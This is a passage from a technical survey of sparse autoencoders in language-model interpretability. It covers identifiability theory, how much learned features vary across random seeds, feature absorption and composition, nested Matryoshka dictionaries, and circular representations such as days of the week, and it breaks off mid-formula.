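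The evidence for readability consists of averages. A median score of 12 shows that many latents in a one-layer model are readable, but such a model has little room for intermediate steps like a counter. Cunningham's group found that readability fell in later layers, as one would expect if those layers held more internal variables. They also suggest other explanations, that SAEs may work less well there and that GPT-4 may fail to describe latents that mainly affect the output. The scores cannot distinguish between these explanations, because a bad latent and a good latent for an obscure variable both look like noise.

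Despite this objection, SAEs can still propose directions, since a researcher could identify the counter by changing it and watching where the network stops. The objection is a bigger problem for ranking dictionaries by how readable their latents are, because a dictionary that omitted the counter, or mixed it into several topics that people can name, would score better than one that had found it. It also weakens the hope of showing that a model is safe by cataloging its latents and reading the labels, because a variable that matters to a plan need not resemble anything in the text.

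## Whether a procedure returns the same units each time

An SAE starts with random weights, so training two of them on the same activations may produce two different lists of units. The procedure then gives no reason to prefer one list to the other. Linguists had this problem with rival phoneme inventories, and statisticians have since found some conditions that rule it out.

A set of units is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions fix it uniquely, apart from trivial changes such as the order and scale of the units. A procedure will return the network's real units every time only if three things are true:

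- The data and the assumptions allow only one set of true units.
- The procedure's objective, such as the SAE loss, has that set as its only best solution.
- Training reaches the best solution.

A procedure can have a single best solution and still not find it on every run, as happened with k-means on the two-neuron layer. At first, grouping by language and grouping by question were equally good solutions. When the question property was three times as strong, grouping by question was the single best solution, but a run that started from the two statements still missed it.

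### Independent sources

Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that each activation is a sum of directions whose strengths vary independently. Its standard form also assumes that there are no more directions than dimensions. Pierre Comon proved in 1994 that, under these assumptions, the data determine the directions up to order and scale, as long as at most one of the strengths is Gaussian.

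The two-neuron layer stores "this text is Spanish" along (1, 1) and "this text is a question" along (1, −1). If half of the texts are Spanish, half are questions, and neither property helps to predict the other, then the two neurons are uncorrelated but not independent. When neuron 1 is 0 or 2, neuron 2 is always 0, and when neuron 1 is 1, neuron 2 is either 1 or −1. An analyst who assumes that units are independent can therefore reject the neurons and accept the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1).

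This would not work if both strengths followed bell curves of equal width. The activations would form a round cloud, which looks the same from every angle, so any two perpendicular directions would have independent strengths, and the neurons would be as good a choice as the properties.

In 2019, Francesco Locatello and colleagues used the same freedom to rotate to prove a limit on learning the separate factors behind unlabeled data. Suppose a program draws pictures from two independent numbers, one for an object's size and one for its brightness. We can convert each number to a bell-curve scale, rotate the pair by 45 degrees and convert back. The two new numbers are still independent and have the same distributions as before, but each now depends on both size and brightness. A second program could start from the new numbers, reverse these steps and draw exactly the same pictures, equally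 often. We can't tell from unlabeled pictures, however many we have, which program made them. Rotating by other angles gives infinitely many more programs that produce the same pictures.

The theorem applies when the factors are independent, the data are unlabeled, and there is no restriction on how the factors produce the data. It is consistent with Comon's theorem because ICA allows only sums of directions, while the conversions in the second program are nonlinear. The theorem shows that a method's success in this setting depends on added assumptions that happen to be true, but it doesn't show that a particular method will fail on particular data.

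### Sparse combinations

Standard ICA doesn't cover superposition, which involves more directions than dimensions. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that sparsity can take the place of statistical independence. Suppose that every activation is a combination of at most k directions from a dictionary of m, that any 2k of those directions are linearly independent, and that the samples cover the possible combinations richly enough. Then any dictionary of m directions that reproduces every activation exactly, using at most k directions at a time, contains the same directions apart from order and scale.

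The number 2k comes from comparing two explanations of one activation. If two different sets of strengths, each using up to k directions, gave the same activation, their difference would be a combination of up to 2k directions that adds up to zero. Linear independence rules this out, so each activation has only one explanation.

The condition holds for k = 1 in the layer that stored French, recipe and code along three directions in a plane, because any two of those directions are independent. All the activations then lie on three rays, so the directions are easy to see. The condition fails for k = 2 because any three directions in a plane are dependent. For example, the activation (1.5, 0.87) can be written as French at 2 plus recipe at 1, or as French at 1 plus code at −1.

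Forbidding negative strengths removes the second explanation if we already know the three directions, but it doesn't help us find them. With two features active at a time, the activations can fill the whole plane, and if we turn all three directions by 90 degrees, the new ones also reproduce every activation from at most two positive strengths.

One version of the theorem assumes k + 1 random samples from every possible set of k directions. For 16 directions with 3 active, that is 4 samples from each of 560 sets, or 2,240. For an SAE with 16,384 latents and 64 active, it is more than 10¹⁸² samples, while researchers train on billions. These numbers are sufficient but may not be necessary, and Hillar and Sommer note that much less data was enough in computer experiments.

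They also describe an encouraging experiment on superposition. In earlier work with colleagues, they had used a random matrix to compress small image patches to half their original number of dimensions, then run sparse coding on the compressed patches. The learned directions looked like noise, but correlating their strengths with the original patches recovered the edge-like patterns that sparse coding finds in uncompressed images, so the units had survived the compression.

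A later paper, *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016), extends the theorem to noisy data, where the recovered directions are close to the true ones but not identical. It also gives some guarantees for a learned dictionary that is larger than the true one. Neither paper guarantees that training will find the dictionary, and Hillar and Sommer leave that question open because the usual algorithms can get stuck in solutions that no small change improves.

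### The conditions in real activations

Language model activations only partly meet these conditions. Independence is the least plausible condition, since "labrador" never applies without "dog". A fixed limit on the number of active features is more plausible, but nobody knows what the limit is or how many features the dictionary should contain.

Linear independence may fail within a small group of directions. With 64 active features, the theorem requires any 128 directions to be independent, and GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions leave room for that. But a model can store the days of the week around a circle. If we count each day as a direction, all seven lie in one plane, so any three are dependent and the theorem no longer applies to the dictionary. A procedure may still be able to identify the plane, even if it can't identify the seven directions in it.

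The assumption of exact reconstruction also fails, because SAEs always leave some error. The theorems therefore show that a sparse dictionary can be identifiable even when it has more directions than dimensions, but not that the dictionary of any particular language model is identifiable.

### Ties in the sparsity penalty

Even if the true units are identifiable, the SAE loss may not single them out. Suppose that a dictionary has two latents with the same direction d, and an activation has strength a along d. One latent can take all of a, or each can take half:

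a·d = (a/2)·d + (a/2)·d

Both solutions give the same reconstruction and the same L1 penalty (the original sparsity penalty), which is λa with one latent and λ(a/2 + a/2) = λa with two. This loss therefore doesn't favor one latent over two. A penalty on the number of active latents, such as JumpReLU's, favors the solution with one. TopK's limit on active latents favors it only if another latent could use the freed place to improve the reconstruction.

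Counting active latents does not break every tie. If d stands for "this text is French", one latent could be active on all French text, or one could be active on French recipes and another, with the same direction, on all other French text. In both cases exactly one latent is active on each French text, so the reconstruction, the L1 penalty and the count are equal. The single latent may be easier for the encoder to compute, but that would be a property of the encoder rather than the network.

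### SAEs that differ only in their random seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much random initialization matters. They trained two TopK SAEs on the output of the sixth feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Each SAE had 32,768 latents and was trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. The two differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights.

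The order of latents is arbitrary, so they first had to pair them up. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They paired the directions that the encoders detect and, separately, the directions that the decoders add up. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. That allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees, which is loose, but two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.04.

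By this rule, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents on the much larger Llama 3 8B shared 30%. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical run had no partner in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents were easy to describe. One responded to "the" and other common words in legal language, but the most similar latent in another run had a similarity of only 0.27 and responded to punctuation and short connecting words.

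Overlap rose with longer training and fell with larger dictionaries and with more active latents. ReLU SAEs trained with the L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, even though the penalty allows ties.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, repeated the experiment on a larger scale. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and calculated how often each latent from one run had a close match in the others. On average a latent reappeared in about 75% of the runs, though most latents reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none. The average is well above Paulo and Belrose's 42%, but the two studies differed in the network, the place in the layer and the dictionary size, and the 2026 study matched latents by decoder direction alone.

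| SAE type | Active latents | Variance explained | Latents found in at least 95% of other runs | Latents found in at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |

The ReLU SAE was again the most stable but reproduced the activations least accurately. The share of TopK latents that almost never reappeared fell with more training, then leveled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

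Different results from different seeds do not show which of the three requirements has failed. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the third, because the SAE loss has many local optima where training can stop. Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of a problem with the first. The latents that rarely reappeared were concentrated in fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and those dimensions were much the same in every run. The SAEs seemed to find the same region but divide it differently.

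To check that this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues generated artificial activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known directions, with eight active at a time. Eighty directions were spread throughout the space and the other 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but the directions they learned in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. We would expect this from Hillar and Sommer's condition, which the directions in the plane violate. Gerasimov and colleagues note that this does not prove that all instability in real SAEs has the same cause.

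### Measuring and improving consistency

In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) think researchers have been too pessimistic. They argue that consistency across runs should be a standard test of an SAE, because otherwise researchers have to interpret the latents again after every new run. Their measure also pairs latents one to one, but it reports the pairs' average similarity, ignoring sign, instead of the share of pairs above a threshold.

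They first tried it on artificial data with 16 directions in eight dimensions, three of them active at a time. They used 50,000 samples, far more than the 2,240 that Hillar and Sommer's theorem requires. TopK SAEs recovered the true directions with an average similarity of 0.97 and agreed with one another about as closely. ReLU SAEs recovered the true directions with an average similarity of 0.63.

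Harder settings lowered the agreement between runs. With 160 latents for 80 true directions, the latents' average similarity was 0.95 to the true directions but only 0.77 between runs, because several latents could fit the same direction and they did so differently in each run. With 80 latents for 800 true directions, the figures were 0.75 and 0.60. Low agreement can therefore mean that a dictionary is either too large or too small.

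On layer 8 of Pythia-160M, TopK SAEs reached an average similarity of about 0.80. That average could come from pairs of latents that all have a similarity of 0.80, or from 80% perfect matches and 20% with no resemblance, so it doesn't show what share of the latents were the same. Song and colleagues tried many training settings and kept the ones that gave the highest agreement, so the figure is closer to the best available than to what a researcher would usually get.

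Agreement depended heavily on how often a latent was active. Average similarity was 0.51 for the rarest latents and 0.96 for the most common. An analyst who hopes to find something rare and unexpected with an SAE therefore has the most reason to be careful with the rarest latents.

Song and colleagues found TopK and a close variant the most consistent types of SAE, but the other two seed experiments found TopK less stable than ReLU. Song and colleagues note that many latents in their ReLU SAE were rarely active, which lowered its average. Gerasimov and colleagues used an extra loss term to revive dead latents, so rarely active latents may explain some of the disagreement, and differences in network and tuning may explain more. For now, it would be unwise to choose a type of SAE for its stability without testing it on the network in question.

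The main claim, that researchers can improve consistency, has held up well. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and used those that reappeared most often to start a new SAE. After brief training, the new SAE was more stable than an ordinary TopK SAE and reproduced the activations almost as accurately. The method requires several training runs instead of one. Stability also depended on what the network had learned, since most of the stable latents disappeared when they used a GPT-2 with random weights.

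*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that good performance does not guarantee that an SAE's features are reproducible, so reproducibility still needs to be tested directly. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends reporting stability across seeds and treating an SAE's latents as one valid approximate decomposition. Treating them this way seems right for a single dictionary.

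### What each type of SAE assumes

Song and colleagues built their artificial data from sparse sums of directions, matching the assumption built into an SAE. On that data, agreement between runs tracked how well they recovered the true directions, but it may not when the assumption is false. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) examined the assumptions that different SAEs build in about how a network arranges its concepts.

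A latent in a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from everything else. If one concept has strength 1 along a direction and another has strength 3, any latent that detects the first by its strength in that direction will also be active for the second. A TopK latent is active only when its value is among the k largest, which makes its boundaries more flexible, but TopK works best when concepts point in different directions. It also uses the same number of active latents regardless of how complex a concept is.

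Hindupur and colleagues tested this on artificial clusters of points, with each cluster standing for a concept. They scored latents with F1, which is 1 only if a latent is active on all of a concept's points and no others. In two dimensions, the best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 for a concept that a straight line could separate from the rest, but no more than about 0.5 for a concept that no straight line could separate. In another test, five clusters varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions respectively. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when the number of active latents exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions. The other types of autoencoder adjusted the number of active latents to suit the cluster.

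Hindupur and colleagues then designed an SAE called SpaDE, which compares each activation with a set of learned points by distance. Its best latents scored 1 for both concepts in two dimensions. The experiments favored SpaDE, because the concepts were mutually exclusive clusters, and a method based on distance ought to do well on those. It could do much worse on properties that combine freely, such as being in Spanish and being a question. The researchers acknowledge that their tests were limited in this way and that SpaDE assumes distance separates concepts.

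The experiments support the view that different types of SAE are not interchangeable. They also imply that agreement between two SAEs of the same type is weaker evidence than it seems, because both will miss the same concepts.

### Stable results that are wrong

A procedure that returns the same units every time is easy to design, but its consistency doesn't make the units any more correct. For example, treating each neuron as a unit, or defining a morpheme as any sequence of three phonemes, would give the same result on every run.

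Agreement can also be an artifact of the setup. Another group matched latents between neighboring layers in Google's Gemma Scope collection, which appeared to show that features persist from layer to layer. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the collection had started from the same seed, and Paulo and Belrose think the matches probably depend on the shared seed.

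The objective itself can produce a stable distortion. Dorrell (2026) analyzed this mathematically in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, setting aside the encoder and working out what must be true of any dictionary that minimizes the reconstruction error plus the L1 penalty. One result concerns a variable that is active most of the time. Suppose a network stores formality along one direction, from −1 for very informal text to 1 for very formal text, with every value equally common.

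Latents can't have negative strengths, so a single latent would need its zero point at the informal end. Its strength would then run from 0 to 2 and average 1. Two latents that point in opposite directions, with their zero point in the middle, would have an average total strength of 0.5. They reproduce the same values with half the penalty, so every well-trained SAE should return two units, regardless of the seed. Dorrell proves that data along one direction never need more than two latents. One is enough when the penalty is small and the variable is at its minimum at least half the time.

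Other researchers had already found such opposing pairs in SAEs for Gemma 2. The pairs disappeared when the researchers let latents take negative strengths. Since the ban on negative strengths was enough to create the pairs, they are no evidence that the network represents "formal" and "informal" as two properties, although a person could reasonably count them as two.

Making training more reliable would not solve this problem. Dorrell shows that if the dictionary is large enough, every local optimum is as good as the best one, so it doesn't matter which one training reaches. For a million activations, the proof requires about 500 billion latents. At that size, one of the best solutions is a useless dictionary with a separate latent for every activation.

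Dorrell also derived a test from the mathematics. An optimal dictionary must satisfy certain conditions on the directions of its latents and on when they are active together. An SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small had no violations among about 14 million pairs of latents on the kind of text used to train it. Violations appeared on French and German Wikipedia, on computer code, and on activations from other layers. The test is therefore an easy way to notice that a dictionary no longer suits the data. But the test uses only the activations, so on its original data an SAE would pass whether the network's later layers used formality as one variable or as two.

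## Whether the units found are atomic

An SAE that returned the same latents on every run could still divide the network's features incorrectly. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it has three properties that researchers would like: it is unique, complete (it includes every feature that an analysis needs) and atomic (none of its units breaks down into smaller ones).

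A dictionary can fail to match a network's features one to one in several ways:

- Feature splitting: one latent in a small dictionary becomes several narrower latents in a larger one, such as "starts with capital E" and "starts with small e".
- Feature absorption: a general latent is inactive on some inputs that it should cover, because a more specific latent is active there. For example, a "starts with E" latent might be inactive on "elephant".
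- Redundancy: several latents have nearly the same direction, so the dictionary lists one unit more than once.

Splitting is often harmless. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) reports separate latents for uppercase and lowercase L in one of the Gemma Scope SAEs, and anyone who wants a single unit for the letter can combine the two. Absorption is harder to notice because the general latent has an obvious name and the examples that activate it most strongly all fit that name.

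### The cost of "starts with E"

The sparsity penalty causes absorption. Suppose a network stores "starts with E" along a direction p and "elephant" along a direction c. The directions are at right angles and have length 1, and each feature has strength 1 when it is present. The activation is then p for an ordinary E word and p + c for "elephant".

An SAE can describe these activations with one latent along p and another along c. It can also keep the first latent along p but leave it inactive on "elephant", and point the second along p + c. Because an SAE's directions must have length 1, the second latent's direction is then (p + c)/√2, and its strength on "elephant" is √2, or about 1.41.

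| Word | Activation | Strengths with separate latents | Strengths with absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| another E word | p | 1 and 0 (total 1) | 1 and 0 (total 1) |
| elephant | p + c | 1 and 1 (total 2) | 0 and 1.41 (total 1.41) |

Both dictionaries have two latents and reconstruct every activation exactly, but absorption lowers the L1 penalty on "elephant" from 2λ to 1.41λ and leaves it unchanged on other words. The loss is therefore lower when the "starts with E" latent does not activate on "elephant". The advantage is even larger with a penalty on the number of active latents, since absorption halves that number on "elephant".

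The encoder can easily do this by detecting the first latent with the direction p − c, which gives a reading of 1 for an ordinary E word and 1 − 1 = 0 for "elephant". Training can also reach this solution gradually. If the second latent includes only half of p, the strengths on "elephant" are 0.5 and 1.12, for a total of 1.62, which is already below 2.

Chanin and colleagues proved a version of this result without the rule about length, in which the total falls from 2 to 1. They also trained a small SAE on four artificial features. It recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when a specific feature could occur only with a more general one, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one. Even when the specific feature came with the general one only 95% of the time, the general latent's strength fell from 1.00 to 0.67 on inputs that had both.

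Absorption resembles Chomsky's example of "took". A linguist who lists *-ed* as the past-tense ending will not find it in "took", just as an analyst will not find the "starts with E" latent active on "elephant". But English itself fuses the verb and its tense in "took", whereas the SAE fuses "starts with E" and "elephant", which the network represents separately.

### First letters in Gemma

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in real models by studying first letters, because the right answer is always known. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labeled examples to detect a property in activations. They then looked for the latent that best matched each probe. No Gemma Scope SAE identified first letters as well as the probes did.

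In layer 3, one latent seems to mean "starts with S". It is inactive on "short", although the model can spell the word, and a latent for "short" itself is active instead. The "short" latent is only about a fifth as similar in direction to the probe as the main S latent is, but it is about five times as strong, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the activation.

Deleting the "short" latent greatly reduced the model's preference for S over other letters. When the researchers first removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction, deleting the rest had no significant effect. The network was therefore using the "starts with S" component, which the "short" latent had absorbed, to identify the letter.

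To measure how common this is, they defined the absorption rate as the share of words the probe classified correctly on which all the main latents for the letter are inactive and one other latent has by far the largest effect on the answer. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds for Gemma and fewer for Llama and Qwen. Larger and sparser dictionaries had higher rates.

In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) later reported an absorption rate of 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE with 65,536 latents, about 40 of them active at a time. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents instead of the number on each input. A rate of 0.49 means that the latents that should detect a word's first letter fail about half the time because of absorption.

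That rate may be an underestimate, because the measure leaves out partial absorption and cases where absorption is spread across several latents. On the other hand, first letters are probably an unusually hard case. Every word has a fixed first letter, so any latent for a particular word can absorb it. A property such as politeness, which has no fixed vocabulary, may be less prone to absorption. Even so, a researcher monitoring a model for deception should not treat an inactive "deception" latent as evidence that deception is absent.

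### Moving latents between dictionaries

A larger SAE might describe the same features as a smaller one in finer detail, or it might include features the smaller one lacks. Leask and colleagues developed SAE stitching to distinguish these cases. They copy a latent from the larger SAE into the smaller one and measure the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent has added missing information, and they call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information and the reconstruction now includes it twice, so they call it a reconstruction latent.

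Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so the researchers used the similarity between directions as a shortcut. In GPT-2 small, a latent usually lowered the error if its cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. The best threshold for Gemma was 0.4, so each model would need its own threshold.

Leask and colleagues compared SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Of the latents in the larger SAE, 657 (43%) were novel by this rule. One responds to the phrase "make sure", and its closest counterparts in the smaller SAE have a similarity of only about 0.3. Adding all the novel latents to the smaller SAE lowered its error by almost 10%, about half of the 18% gap between the two SAEs. Random differences between training runs explain little of the novelty, since 94% of latents had a counterpart when they compared SAEs of the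 same size.

They then swapped the remaining latents for related ones in the larger SAE, one group at a time, which mainly reduced the number of latents active on each token. By alternating these two steps, they moved gradually from a dictionary of 768 latents to one of 12,288.

Stitching only compares a dictionary with a larger one, so it can show that a dictionary is incomplete but not that it is complete. The error was still falling at the largest sizes trained, from 1.21 with 49,152 latents to 1.14 with 98,304.

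### Decomposing the latents

Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary, which suggested they were combinations. Suppose a network represents three colors and three shapes. Six latents can describe every colored shape, with two active at a time. Nine latents, one for each combination such as "blue square", can do the same with only one active at a time. If the directions are at right angles and each feature has strength 1, using the nine latents lowers the total strength from 2 to 1.41, just as absorption did for "elephant".

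Researchers call this feature composition. Unlike absorption, it can happen when neither feature implies the other, if the dictionary has room for the combinations. An SAE with enough latents therefore becomes more like a clustering method, which needed 1,024 groups to distinguish ten properties.

To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, which is an SAE that decomposes the directions of another SAE's latents. They started with an SAE of 49,152 latents for GPT-2 small and described each latent's direction with about four of 2,304 meta-latents. The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the directions. Their examples include:

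| Latent | Meta-latents |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | initial capital E, fame, science, German, electricity, astronomy and space |
| Rugby | initial R, Ireland, sports and their leagues |
| Android | operating systems, cities in California, mobile phones |

The meta-latents for initial E and R are what we would expect if the Einstein and rugby latents had absorbed their first letters.

Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick that latent from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, but the four wrong options were random latents, so roughly accurate descriptions would often have been enough. The meta-latents also closely resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. Replacing each meta-latent's direction with the closest direction from such an SAE made the reconstruction only slightly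 worse.

This is good evidence that many latents have parts in common, but it doesn't show that they consist only of those parts. Nearly half of the variance remains unexplained, and some of it may be specific to Einstein. A network could also give related features similar directions without building them from shared parts. The meta-SAE has its own limit on active latents, so its meta-latents may themselves be combinations. The method gives no rule for when to stop decomposing.

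Leask and colleagues are uncertain whether canonical units exist. They recommend trying SAEs of several sizes and choosing the one that best suits the task.

### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann and colleagues tried to remove the incentive for absorption. Their Matryoshka SAE contains several nested dictionaries, each including all the latents of the smaller ones. In the version for Gemma-2-2B, the smallest dictionary is the first 2,048 latents and the largest is all 65,536, with three sizes in between. Each dictionary must reconstruct the activation using only its own latents, and training minimizes the sum of their errors.

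Suppose that the "starts with E" latent is in the smallest dictionary and the "elephant" latent is only in a larger one. If the first latent is active on "elephant", the smallest dictionary returns p and misses c, for a squared error of 1. If it is inactive, that dictionary returns nothing and the error is 2. With an L1 penalty, absorption would reduce the penalty by 0.59λ but add 1 to the error, so it would lower the loss only if λ were large. This protection disappears if both latents are in the smallest dictionary.

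With about 40 active latents, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for the BatchTopK SAE. It needed only one latent for each first letter, while the BatchTopK SAE used three on average. In a separate comparison with smaller dictionaries, a meta-SAE explained 42% of the variance in the Matryoshka SAE's directions and 55% in the BatchTopK SAE's, which suggests that the Matryoshka SAE's latents are less composite. Deleting its latents for one concept also did less damage to other concepts.

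Bussmann and colleagues give an example from a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including the names Lily and Sue. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent was inactive on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had specific latents for the names and a general latent for female words that was still active on those names.

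Nesting has some drawbacks. The Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance in Gemma's activations instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer. On a chess-playing model, it did about as well as other types of SAE when few latents were active and slightly worse when many were. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) warns that nesting does not guarantee that the same useful features will recur across runs or sparsity levels. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) proposes a different design for hierarchical features, based on matching pursuit, which chooses latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next.

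### Units at several sizes

Bussmann and colleagues blame these problems on the SAE's sparsity objective, which treats features as a flat list even though many features form a hierarchy. Every comma is a punctuation mark, for example, and a network may use both categories. On this view, we should expect to find units of several sizes. Linguists likewise use phonemes, morphemes and words, because different rules of a language apply to each.

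This is a good reply to the demand for one correct dictionary size, and it makes splitting look reasonable, but it is less convincing as a defense of absorption. "Starts with S, except for *short*" is not a natural category at any level, and the deletion experiment showed that Gemma used the S direction for "short" even though the S latent was inactive.

Researchers must also choose how many levels to use. Bussmann and colleagues chose five nested dictionaries after trying three and ten. Three led to more absorption, while ten made the reconstructions less accurate and the latents harder to interpret. These are sensible reasons for preferring one SAE to another, but they don't establish how many levels the network has.

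### Latents that act as groups

A unit may also be larger than a single latent. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom searched SAEs for GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B for latents that are active on the same tokens more often than if they were independent. They scored each pair by dividing the number of tokens on which both latents are active by the number on which at least one is. They kept only the strongest links, which left small groups of latents.

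One group of latents in the first layer of GPT-2 small has a latent for each day of the week and an eighth that links them. An analyst who labeled the latents one at a time would probably mistake the eighth for a second Tuesday latent. Its role becomes clear only in combination with the others, where it indicates that the token has no space before it.

In Gemma, another group of latents represents amounts. For "many of", the "some of" latent activates more strongly than the "all of" latent, and for "almost all of" the order is reversed. The relative strengths therefore carry information that would be lost if we recorded only which latents are active.

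Clarke and colleagues found that most latents in these groups still make sense individually, and that the groups become smaller and less common as dictionaries grow. They suggest that a small SAE may have to combine general latents because it has no room for more specific ones. Some groups may therefore reflect dictionary size more than the network's organization. A larger dictionary reduces this problem but creates more opportunities for absorption and composition.

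### Measuring a whole dictionary

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, define an atomic unit as one to which an explanation assigns influence directly, without dividing it further. This makes atomicity depend on the chosen level of detail, so "comma" and "punctuation mark" could each be atomic in a different explanation. From this definition they derive five requirements for a dictionary:

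- No two latents represent the same concept.
- Every concept has a latent.
- No latent mixes unrelated concepts.
- No latent is dead.
- Only a few latents are active on each input.

They argue that a simple average over all latents can hide problems in the few that matter most, so they rank latents by dominance, a latent's average share of the total strength on an input. In the SAEs they examined, the ten most frequently active latents, out of thousands in each dictionary, had a median combined share of 7.8%. However, dominance measures a latent's share of the SAE's description, which may differ from its influence on the model's output.

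In one test for mixed concepts, a language model writes a description of a latent from examples. A judge model then uses the description to rank three new texts by how strongly they activate the latent. Guessing would get the order right one time in six. Across more than 600 SAEs, the judge ranked the texts correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% of the time for the rest.

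Zhang and Wang interpret this gap as hidden polysemanticity. The gap is small, and about a third of the SAEs do not show it. It was between five and six percentage points for TopK and BatchTopK SAEs and four for Matryoshka SAEs, while JumpReLU SAEs had no significant gap. A low score could also come from a single variable that is hard to describe, such as the loop counter above. But Zhang and Wang also tested SAEs on artificial data with known concepts, where they did not need a language model's descriptions. The most dominant latents were again less likely to be confined to a single concept, which makes hidden polysemanticity a more plausible explanation.

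Their results on redundancy are clearer. They counted two latents as redundant if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the median SAE, latents in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active latent.

Some of these partners are active on mostly different tokens. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, one latent responds to "the" and another to "whose" and other possessives. In the sample, the first was active on 316 tokens and the second on 57, with only seven in common. Yet their directions have a similarity of 0.74. When Zhang and Wang added each direction separately to activations where neither latent was active, both directions raised the model's score for the same target word, by 0.56 and 0.61 on average.

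Zhang and Wang call this pattern feature sharding. The sparsity penalty does not discourage it. In the earlier example, two latents with the same direction divided French text between them without increasing the penalty. Among pairs with similar directions, 21.5% were active in largely separate places, and in another 15.3%, one latent was active mostly where the other was too. Someone who read only the examples for the two Pythia latents would count two units, but someone who compared their effects on the target word might count one.

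## Representations that are continuous or built from parts

Splitting, absorption and sharding count as mistakes only if a dictionary has a list of separate units to match. Some of what a network stores may not form such a list. For example, the time of year varies smoothly, with no point where one unit stops and the next starts. And in "the dog chased the cat", the network has to represent a word together with its position in the sentence.

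### Days of the week on a circle

The best-known example is the days of the week, which are arranged in a circle. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) wanted to distinguish features that need several dimensions from combinations of simpler ones. They called a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of its axes splits it into parts that vary independently or parts that are never active together. The latitude and longitude of a place might be two independent features, and breeds of dog might be separate features that exclude one another. Points spread around a circle can't be split in either way, because a point's horizontal position limits its vertical position to at most two values, and nearly every point has nonzero values for both.

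To look for such features, they clustered SAE latents by the similarity of their directions and reconstructed activations from one cluster at a time. In GPT-2, the reconstructions from one cluster showed the days of the week in order around a circle. Two other clusters gave similar circles for the months and for the years of the 20th century. Their statistical tests ranked all three in the top 28 of 1,000 clusters. They did not know why so few of the other clusters were interpretable.

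They then gave two larger models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, sentences to complete, such as "Two days from Monday is". They replaced the model's position on the circle with the position for another day and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 has the same circles but answered only 8 of the 49 questions about days correctly. A network can therefore represent days in a circle and still be unable to calculate with it.

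### How clusters and latents cover a circle

Suppose a layer stores the time of year as an angle θ, with the activation (cos θ, sin θ). New Year's Day is at (1, 0), early April is near (0, 1), early July is near (−1, 0) and early October is near (0, −1). Neuron 1 is close to 0 in both early April and early October, so it can't distinguish them. Projecting the activation onto any other direction also gives nearly every date the same value as one other date. Identifying every date therefore takes two such values, even though the time of year is a single variable.

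If every date is equally common, k-means with four clusters cuts the circle into four equal arcs. The arcs can start anywhere, because rotating them leaves the k-means objective J unchanged. Someone reading the examples might reasonably label the clusters as seasons. But two dates a day apart can fall in different clusters while two dates almost three months apart share one, and the cluster numbers don't show which dates are close.

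An SAE also covers the circle in pieces. Four latents that point along (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) can reconstruct every date exactly. A date that lies on one of these directions needs a total strength of 1, but a date halfway between two of them needs 0.71 of each, or 1.41. With n evenly spaced latents, the total for a halfway date is

1 / cos(180°/n)

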